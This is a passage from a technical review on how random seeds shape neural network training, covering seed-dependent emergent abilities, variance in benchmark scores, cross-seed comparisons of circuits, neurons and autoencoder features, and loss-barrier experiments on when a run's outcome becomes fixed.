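Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. One explanation is that a model needs a certain size to learn them. Another is that the scoring creates the jump, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers doesn't show steady progress until the answers are completely right. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that models of the same size may or may not learn the ability depending on their seed, and that the odds of success rise gradually with size. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they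 see a jump when one model fails and the next larger one succeeds.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that each run either learns a skill and scores 100, or fails and scores 0.

| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | 25% | 25 | 0 | 43 |
| 3 | 45% | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 65% | 65 | 100 | 48 |
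| 5 | 85% | 85 | 100 | 36 |

The mean rises by the same 20 points at each step, although no run scores near it. The median jumps from 0 to 100 between sizes 3 and 4, even though the chance of success rises no faster there than at earlier steps. A laboratory that trained one model at each size would see a single clean jump 57% of the time, and the jump could come at any of the four steps. In another 41% of cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded. The variation between seeds grows and then shrinks as models get larger, so a larger model may be more or less predictable than a smaller one, depending on the sizes compared.

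Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small models trained to add numbers. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each size, the scores at many sizes fell into a high group and a low group. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. A minimum size was still necessary, because single-layer models never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did.

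The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring did not create them.

They did not have the resources to pretrain a large language model many times, so they approximated it. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. In the version with 500 million weights, when MMLU made up 5% of the data, nearly every run scored close to zero because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice format. When MMLU made up 10%, some runs still scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs performed at about the level of guessing or better. In the version with 1.5 billion weights, all runs reached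 that level with only 10%.

This experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining than the number of runs suggests. All the runs took most of their weights from one pretrained model and were relearning a format that model had already learned. Full pretraining might produce such a skill more reliably because each run sees far more data, or less reliably because everything else in the model also varies between runs.

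A third experiment trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra capacity let models apply a rule consistently, but not always the correct one. Changing the training data to favour the correct rule made models more likely to learn it, but models trained with some seeds still learned the wrong one.

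### Stable averages and unstable abilities

The average loss usually varies very little between runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports training models with 1.5 billion weights on three separately sampled sets of a billion tokens. For a given batch size and training length, the loss on held-out text was about 3.0, with a standard deviation between 0.0002 and 0.0032.

Runs that differ this little in average loss can still differ greatly in one ability. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 0.5% to 74%. The loss on that token falls by about 5, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0005, which ordinary variation between runs could easily mask. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the training losses of the 80 runs formed one smooth group while their losses on MMLU split into clusters, so nobody could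 have identified the failed runs from training loss alone.

Loss can also make larger models look more stable than they are. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) compares BERT models of several sizes trained on chemical structures, with five seeds per size. The margin of error on the held-out loss fell from 0.0053 for the smallest model to 0.0011 for the largest. But the loss itself fell from 0.47 to 0.14, so the margin only fell from 1.1% of the loss to 0.8%.

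Averaging over many tests has a similar effect, because a run that does well on one test may do badly on another. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights to the 90% point, then completed the training three times, on different data each time. The average over ten tests was between 55.5% and 55.7%, while scores on a test of common sense ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The three runs shared the first 90% of training, so the comparison leaves out any variation from that part.

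Full runs show a similar contrast. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed, but HellaSwag and the prediction of Wikipedia text were relatively stable. HellaSwag was also the most stable test in the table of 7-billion-weight models above, so it is useful for comparing two training recipes but understates how much runs differ.

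### Evidence from 2026

Cost still limits how often researchers repeat larger runs. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn faster after a brief warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. Their experiments with 3-billion-weight models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. They therefore ran almost every configuration once and repeated only the central comparison, running three seeds with the bracket warm-up and three without.

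The main result held for all three seeds, with the warm-up raising the average over ten tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Without the warm-up, that average varied by only 0.5 points across seeds. The warm-up's effect on BLiMP, a grammar test, was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points, so a researcher with one seed could have reported slight harm or a modest benefit. BLiMP scores were also unstable within a run. In one longer run, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 64.4% between 84 and 100 billion tokens, while the average over the ten other tests rose from 56.8% to 59.1%. A difference between two finished models may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

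Results from three seeds of one configuration reveal little about other configurations. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers the same kind of warm-up in several languages, reports unexpectedly high variance across three runs of identical setups, both for models with 154 million weights and for larger ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues used much larger batches than most earlier work on the method, which should make each update less noisy and may explain why their gains were steadier.

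The largest model in this group of studies had one of the widest spreads in scores, although only its fine-tuning was repeated. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a Qwen model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. The team compared several datasets and training schedules before repeating one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect the team had measured from changing the data or recipe, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

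Much of what went wrong in the weak run was the format of its answers. It left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs, and it scored about 20 points lower on logic. The smaller Qwen models had similar format failures, but three runs are too few to establish that there are two groups. Other properties barely differed between the runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words.

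One effect of the recipe did survive, a difference of 6.9 points estimated from 15 separately trained models. For the others, the team calculated how many seeds a fair test would need. If the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, as the three runs suggested, detecting a 6.3-point difference nine times out of ten would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. These figures are uncertain because three runs are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

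## Comparing the internal mechanisms of repeated runs

Networks with identical accuracy can depend on different numbers of internal components, as He and colleagues found when they trained 30 networks to track parity (odd or even). Researchers have also compared individual neurons, groups of neurons and whole algorithms, and two networks can match at one of these levels but differ at another. The clearest cases are small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers can sometimes work out the entire calculation the network performs.

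### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small networks learn at least two ways to do such sums. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) explains that in both, the network places the numbers on a circle.

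The clock method adds angles. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, so adding two angles requires multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

The pizza method starts by averaging the two positions, which needs no multiplication. The average is the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and for 11 and 3, in the direction of 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the line that crosses the face from 1 to 7. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line through the centre, and together the lines cut the face into slices. The network finds the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls.

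| Sum | Positions | Total angle (clock) | Midpoint (pizza) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 60° | At 1, on the rim |
| 8 + 6 | 240° and 180° | 420°, or 60° | Towards 7, 87% of the way to the rim |
| 11 + 3 | 330° and 90° | 420°, or 60° | Towards 1, 50% of the way to the rim |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | 420°, or 60° | At the centre |

The last row shows where the pizza method fails. The hours 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, although 9 + 3 = 0. The scores that the two methods give to a possible answer c show the same difference, where θ is the angle of one step:

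Clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. If the number of hours is odd, some pairs are nearly opposite but none exactly so. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. Copies that arrange the numbers around the circle in different orders are weak on different pairs, so they can make up for each other's weak pairs.

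The networks switched sharply between the two methods as Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Width and attention strength are both part of the training recipe, so the experiment shows that a modest change to the recipe can change the method a network learns, but it does not show that a new seed can.

The two methods may also be versions of a more general one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both a pizza network and a clock network as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem. On a clock face, the theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify an hour. For 8 + 6, the remainders after dividing by 3 are 2 and 0, which add to 2. The remainders after dividing by 4 are 0 and 2, which also add to 2. Only the hour 2 leaves a remainder of 2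 in both cases. The networks use approximate spacings instead of exact remainders. In the pizza network, which added numbers modulo 59, one group of neurons responded to numbers about four apart, which narrowed the answer to roughly every fourth number. Groups with other spacings narrowed it further.

### The same algorithm with different parts

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) directly tested the effect of the seed using tasks from group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies sets of reversible operations. The turns of a clock hand by whole numbers of hours form one such set, and the 120 ways of reordering five cards form another. Doing any two operations from a set in turn has the same effect as a single operation in that set, which the networks learned to identify.

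The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues found relies on what mathematicians call a representation. This assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. The network proceeds in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the combined operation.
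3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies this result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when c is the right answer.

For a clock hand, each matrix describes a rotation, and the total in step 3 is 2cos(θ(a + b − c)), twice the clock method's score. The clock method is therefore a special case of the algorithm.

Most groups have several representations, so networks trained from different seeds can learn different ones. On a clock face, one representation turns the hand by 30° per hour and another by 150°. With 150° steps, 8 and 6 become 1,200° and 900°, which add up to 2,100°, or 300° after removing full turns. The hour 2 is also at 300°, so a network with this representation gets the same answer. A network that uses both representations separates the right answer from the others by a wider margin. With 30° steps alone, the right answer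 scores 2 and its neighbours score 1.73, whereas with both, the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores above 2.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But the networks did not all learn the same representations. In 50 further runs on the card-reordering task, networks most often learned two of the six useful representations, usually the same two, while some runs learned more. One representation never appeared. The networks consistently learned the simplest representation first. It records only whether a reordering amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, so it leaves 60 of the 120 answers possible and cannot solve the task alone.

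Across seeds, networks learned some representations much more often than others. Simplicity and efficiency did not fully explain which ones were common, since networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than a close relative that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues call this result weak universality, meaning that the same principles appear in every network but the particular features and circuits vary. Under strong universality, the features and circuits would recur too. Similarly, bacteria in Lenski's experiment acquired mutations in many of the same genes but rarely at the same position.

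The evidence that every network used this algorithm is stronger for some tasks than for others. In the main card-reordering network, the outputs that the algorithm predicted had 70% lower loss than the network's full outputs. For transformers that added numbers modulo 118, keeping only the parts that fit the algorithm raised the average loss from almost zero to about 0.26. Guessing would give about 4.8, so the algorithm explained most, but not all, of what these transformers did.

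### Matching neurons in language models

Researchers cannot yet write out a language model's full algorithm, so they usually compare runs part by part. Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Feed-forward layers contain neurons, which process each token separately.

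In one of the first comparisons of this kind, Yixuan Li and colleagues (2015) found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). This means small groups of neurons in two networks can carry the same information even if no neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

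Suppose network A has one neuron that measures an object's height and another that measures its width. Network B has one neuron for height plus width and another for height minus width. B's two values determine height and width exactly, so both pairs carry the same information. But if height and width vary independently and by the same amount, each neuron in A has a correlation of only about 0.71 (ignoring the sign) with each neuron in B. If a network spread every quantity evenly over 100 neurons instead of two, the correlations would fall to 0.1.

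Gurnee and colleagues looked for one-to-one matches between neurons in language models. They took five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that other researchers had retrained with different seeds. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline obtained by randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models. They called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5.

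In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the threshold of 0.5, or a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in the small version of GPT-2 and 1.26% in a Pythia model of similar size. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. But a neuron with a good match in one copy generally had an almost equally good match in the others, which would not happen if the matches were chance resemblances between two particular models.

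Most of the universal neurons had a recognizable role. Some responded to a single word, others to text about Canada or Japan, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded mainly to that letter. The rest of the network also showed regularities that one-to-one matching missed. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens became more common past the halfway layer, and neurons that lower such probabilities became much more common near the final layer. Neurons with similar functions therefore appeared at similar depths in each model, even though few individual neurons matched.

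### When attention heads form, and where

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. Such heads are useful to almost any language model, so they should be among the easiest to find in every run. Trott measured them at 16 checkpoints during training, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

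In all 36 models, strong attention to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve depending only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest previous-token head. But checkpoints at this stage are about a factor of two apart in training steps, so differences of several hundred steps between runs could go undetected. This stage also falls within the period when Fehlauer and colleagues saw the predictions of different Pythia seeds diverge, so models can acquire the same component at about the same time while their outputs become less alike.

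The position of these heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in one of two neighbouring layers, depending on the seed. Only differences between layers are informative, since heads within a layer can swap places without changing what the model computes. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not how the model used the information, so heads that look alike may play different roles.

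In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared a whole model's organization across seeds. They trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights from four different seeds. For each token in a sample of text, they estimated how each of the 16 attention heads was involved in predicting it. They then drew maps in which tokens with similar patterns of involvement lay close together. The same kinds of tokens, such as numbers or the ends of words, occupied similar parts of the map for all four seeds, and the maps developed in similar ways during training.

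This is evidence of broad similarity, but not of matching circuits. Wang and colleagues compared the maps by eye, and flattening 16 measurements into a map distorts some distances. In their main model, a single direction accounted for about 95% of the variation at the end of training, so maps could look very similar even if functions were split differently among the heads.

### How many heads carry the answer

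He and colleagues went beyond attention patterns by testing which heads a model's answer depends on. They gave their language models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Each test paired such a sentence with a second one that repeated the other name, making "John" the right answer. As in the odd-and-even experiment, they swapped in activity from the second sentence, this time the outputs of a chosen set of attention heads, and checked whether the answer to the first changed to "John".

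They tested five small GPT-2 models that differ only in their seed and come from the same retraining project as the models that Gurnee and colleagues used. Each model has 144 attention heads. In each one, they tried every combination of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences, as well as every pair among all 144 heads. The table shows how often the best set of each size changed the answer, and includes OpenAI's original GPT-2 small.

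| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Layers of the smallest set for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |
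| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |

The five equally accurate models have different circuits, but they are more alike than that summary might suggest. In each model, exactly one pair of heads passes the 90% threshold. One head is always in layer 8, and the other is in layer 10 in four models and layer 9 in the fifth. The pairs for seeds 49 and 343 only just pass, so a 91% threshold would have divided the models the same way as the 95% threshold did.

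The best pair in OpenAI's model changed the answer less than half the time, compared with at least 90% for the others. This difference is not an effect of the seed, because OpenAI's model was trained with a different recipe. The gap between the recipes is much larger than any gap between the five seeds.

Circuit size can also change during a single run. He and colleagues followed one of the five models through the second half of its training. At the 95% threshold, its circuit grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two, while accuracy on the task stayed above 97%. Circuit sizes at the end of training differ between seeds by no more than this change within one run. A researcher who compares one checkpoint from each run could therefore attribute to the seed a difference that would have disappeared a few thousand steps earlier or later.

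### Certifying a claim about a circuit

Sampling error can also create differences between circuits, because researchers normally estimate a circuit's success rate from a limited number of prompts. In simulations by He and colleagues, estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims about circuit size 38% of the time when the best set of heads was half a point below the threshold. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was still 16%.

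He and colleagues developed a test that limits this risk. Suppose the claim is that a certain pair of heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time. A simplified version of the test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each success, it multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. After each failure, it multiplies the score by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is:

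0.9 · (0.95/0.90) + 0.1 · (0.05/0.10) = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1

The score then does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues, and is even lower if the success rate is below 90%. The researcher can therefore accept the claim when the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of accepting a false one. If the true success rate is 97.5%, the score typically takes about 85 trials to reach 20.

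The full method scores every candidate set of heads under several assumed success rates, then averages the scores. One strong set is enough to raise the average, so the method works without an accurate estimate for every weak one. The number of trials depends mainly on how far the best set's success rate is above the threshold. The median was 391 trials for seed 81, whose best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time, and 43,756 for seed 49, whose best pair succeeded 90.7% of the time. Seed 49's margin above the threshold was about eleven times smaller and its test took about 112 times as many trials, which fits the inverse-square rule that He and colleagues derived.

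Showing that no smaller circuit would work is harder, because the test has to rule out every smaller set. In larger models, ruling out all single heads took roughly 1,000 trials, while ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights, so the method is practical at that scale. Those models were trained with different recipes, so the results don't show how the seed affects a circuit. A certificate also applies only to the kind of prompt tested, and two models with certified circuits of the same size may use them differently.

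### Differences that come from the measuring tool

Researchers often study a model with a tool that they also have to train, such as a sparse autoencoder. This small network expresses the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list it has learned. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency. The autoencoder starts from random weights, so it has its own seed.

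Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much this seed matters. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same finished model, with the same data in the same order. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the two as shared only if they were similar both in what activated them and in what they contributed to the reconstruction. The two autoencoders trained on a Pythia model with 160 million weights shared 42% of their features. Much larger autoencoders trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

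Many features that appeared in only one of two autoencoders still had clear descriptions, though shared features were easier to describe on average. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful description of a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

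The amount of overlap depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Longer training increased it, and a longer list of features reduced it. An older design was more stable, and earlier studies that used it with shorter lists found over 90% of features shared on GPT-2. So the seed dependence comes partly from the particular tools and could shrink as they improve.

A comparison between two training runs is easy to misread because autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two models and finds that the autoencoders share 40% of their features. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 42%, almost all of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders rather than the models. The researcher needs several autoencoders for each model to find this out, just as biologists needed several copies of each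 bacterial strain to separate history from chance.

Methods that search for circuits have a similar problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models copy a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". They used a common automated method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter most. They sorted tokens into four bands, from rare to common, and added a control sample drawn according to token frequency. They ran the search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

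Circuits from the same model often looked quite different. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and repeating the search with the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits. But the connections that seemed specific to one kind of token worked for the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The model apparently had several redundant routes, and small differences in the data affected which ones the search kept.

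Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two tasks used different components. Their method found different circuits for the two tasks, which were not interchangeable. For the Pythia models, the tests could have missed accuracy differences smaller than one or two points. The study did not compare seeds, but it shows that circuit diagrams can differ even within a single model. Diagrams from two runs need the same kind of check, such as repeating the search on each model.

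### Rotated coordinates

Two models might also use the same features in different coordinates, like two maps of the same city drawn with north at different angles. The layers of a transformer pass information through a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which has 512 entries in Pythia-70m. The random starting weights are not biased towards any direction in this 512-dimensional space, so two models could store the same feature in different directions.

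McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that most of the difference between seeds is a rotation of the models' internal activity. The evidence comes from nine Pythia-70m models and a much smaller transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann trained an autoencoder on one Pythia model and used it to reconstruct the activity of the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always giving the average, the scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. When McCann applied the single rotation that best aligned each model's activity with the first model's, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

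The improvement is large, but high reconstruction scores do not show that the features match. In the bracket-tracking model, the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise that had the same average and overall spread as real activity. It scored only slightly higher, between 0.976 and 0.990, on rotated activity from other seeds. The rotation may mainly have aligned the overall spread of the activity.

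In a more direct test, McCann checked whether individual features responded to the same tokens in two Pythia models. Before the rotation, at most 8% of features had a correlation above 0.5 between models. Afterwards, the share was between 15% and 51%, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore revealed a good deal of common structure, but in most layers more than half of the features still did not match well. McCann attributes the remaining mismatch to a smaller difference that no rotation can remove.

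Another of McCann's results fits poorly with random rotation. When each Pythia model had its own autoencoder, at least 99% of features in the middle layers had a counterpart pointing in a similar direction (a cosine above 0.5) without any rotation. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, and even the best match among thousands would rarely be much above 0.2. If one model's features were a random rotation of another's, few should have matched. The features may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept some of their original directions. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this happened in a study of Google's Gemma models, where all the autoencoders had the same seed.

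The coordinates also shift within a single run. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model at step 3,000 scored −0.86 on the same model at step 143,000, and 0.73 after a rotation. If an autoencoder fails to transfer between two models, that is therefore weak evidence that they have different features.

Rotation cannot explain the low share of matching neurons in GPT-2. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to the weighted sum of its inputs, so mixing several neurons would normally change what the layer computes. The residual stream has no such step between layers, so two models can share many directions in it, up to a rotation, and still have few neurons in common.

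### Choosing a level of description

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four ways in which networks can match: in their outputs, in the steps of their calculation, in the information they store, and in their individual components. A match at a more detailed level does not always guarantee a match at the more abstract levels, as modular addition shows.

Three networks, A, B and C, could all add correctly on a clock with 59 hours. A and B could both use the clock method but place the numbers on different circles, while C could use the pizza method with the same circles as A.

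| What is compared | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| Circles that store the numbers | Different | Same |
| Steps of the calculation | Same | Different |
| Approximate remainder method | Same | Same |

A researcher who compared only the stored information would conclude that A resembles C and differs from B, while one who compared the steps would conclude that A resembles B and differs from C. Both would be right, and more precise measurements would not resolve the disagreement.

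The useful level of comparison depends on what the researcher wants to carry over from one run to another. A researcher who finds a harmful neuron in one model and wants to delete its counterpart in another needs a one-to-one match between neurons, which the GPT-2 results suggest will usually not exist. Reusing a direction in the residual stream requires matching subspaces and probably a rotation to align them. Predicting which inputs will cause errors may require knowing the steps of the computation.

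More abstract descriptions recur more often partly because they rule out less. The remainder description fits both the clock and the pizza, so it doesn't imply that a pizza network will be less certain about numbers on nearly opposite sides of its circle. The description in terms of steps does imply this, and a researcher can easily test it by taking several sums with the same answer and varying the distance between the two inputs. The clock method gives the right answer the same score each time, while the score from each copy of the pizza method falls as the inputs approach opposite sides of its circle.

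## Experiments on when a run's outcome becomes fixed

Comparing finished networks can show that two runs ended differently, but not when they diverged. To find out, researchers copy a network partway through training and continue training the copies, either with the data in different orders or on the same data after slightly changing one copy. These are, respectively, the identical and altered versions of Gould's replay. Both methods need a rule for deciding whether two finished networks count as the same outcome, and researchers usually use the loss barrier.

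### The loss barrier

A network's weights form a list of numbers, so a researcher can average two networks position by position. Mixing them in other proportions gives a series of networks on the straight line between the two. The loss barrier measures how far the loss on this line rises above what the two ends would suggest:

barrier = max [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − (αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)) ], for α from 0 to 1

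Here A and B are the two sets of weights, L is the loss and α is the share of A in the mixture. Suppose A has a loss of 0.10, B has a loss of 0.14, and the rise is greatest at the halfway point, where the loss is 0.92. The average of the two networks' losses is 0.12, so the barrier is 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly connected, and researchers treat them as lying in the same low-loss region.

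Two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier between them, because a barrier shows only that the loss rises when their weights are mixed. The two small networks in the earlier example of permutation symmetry contain the same two units in opposite order, so they give the same output for every input. Halfway between them, w₁ and w₂ are both zero, because 1 and −1 cancel, so the halfway network outputs 0 for every input. The original networks both output 8 for x = 4 and 12 for x = −4. If those are the right answers and the loss is the average squared error, both original networks have a loss of 0 and the halfway network has a loss of (64 + 144) / 2 = 104, so the barrier is 104.

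Researchers can allow for this by reordering the units of one network to match the other before measuring the barrier. They can also make the opposite mistake and treat two linearly connected networks as equivalent. Such networks can give different answers to individual items, because the loss is an average over many items.

### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used the barrier to find when the region a run will reach becomes fixed. For many values of k, they trained an image classifier for k steps, made copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own data order and its own random alterations to the pictures. They measured the barrier using the error rate instead of the loss, taking the highest error on the line between two trained copies and subtracting the average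 error of the two copies. They averaged the result over nine pairs of copies for each k, and called a network stable if the average was below two percentage points.

Copies made at step 0 shared only their starting weights. For every network except the smallest, the error between these copies rose to the level of random guessing. The error hardly rose between copies made somewhat later.

| Network | Training pictures | Copies linearly connected from |
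|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training (step 1,000) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% of training (step 2,000) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% of training |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% of training |

These figures are based on error on the test images. When error was measured on the training images instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested.

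Copies split late in training might appear stable only because they have fewer and smaller steps left. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the full number of training steps after the split and restarted the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so for these two networks the stability came from the state they had reached by the split.

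In the first 2,000 steps of ResNet-20's training, the final region is unpredictable because the same weights can lead to different ones. After that, the potentiation of one region (the share of restarts that reach it) is close to 100%. The outcome still depends causally on the state at step 2,000. Two copies made at the start have already diverged by then, and each reaches its own region whatever data order follows, as in the two-well process described earlier. However, nine pairs could easily miss an escape that happens once in fifty restarts.

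The barrier does not show what in the early state determines the region. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests one candidate, the largest of the simpler components that add up to a weight matrix. Linearly connected networks tend to share these components. When the researchers added random noise early enough to disturb the components long before they had converged, the finished networks had barriers between them and no longer shared their largest components. The noise may have caused these two changes separately, so the experiment does not prove that shared components keep networks in one region.

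### One small change at a chosen moment

Frankle and colleagues trained the copies on different data for the rest of the run. A large barrier could therefore mean that the network was sensitive to disturbances or that it received many of them. Making one change and then training both copies identically distinguishes between these explanations.

In an early version of this experiment, described in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one starting weight in an image classifier by the smallest amount the computer could represent. In one case the weight went from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the accuracy of the two networks was 41.3% and 30.9%, and at the end of training it was 90.1% and 90.0%. Across 100 runs with such changes, pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test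 images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied.

The one-bit change made runs disagree almost as much as a new seed did, as in Jordan's similar experiment. This explains why the effects of different sources of randomness overlap. Hardware nondeterminism is enough to make runs diverge, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the losses of two post-training runs with the same seed separated at the third step. But the one-bit change altered no test answers in networks with no hidden layer, and it produced only about half the usual disagreement in a network that recognized handwritten digits.

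Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how the effect of disturbing a network's weights depends on when in training the disturbance occurs. They trained ResNet-20 for a chosen number of steps, copied it and added a small disturbance to one copy. They then trained both copies with the same data order and no other randomness. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. By about step 125 of 25,000 (0.5% of training), the same disturbances produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

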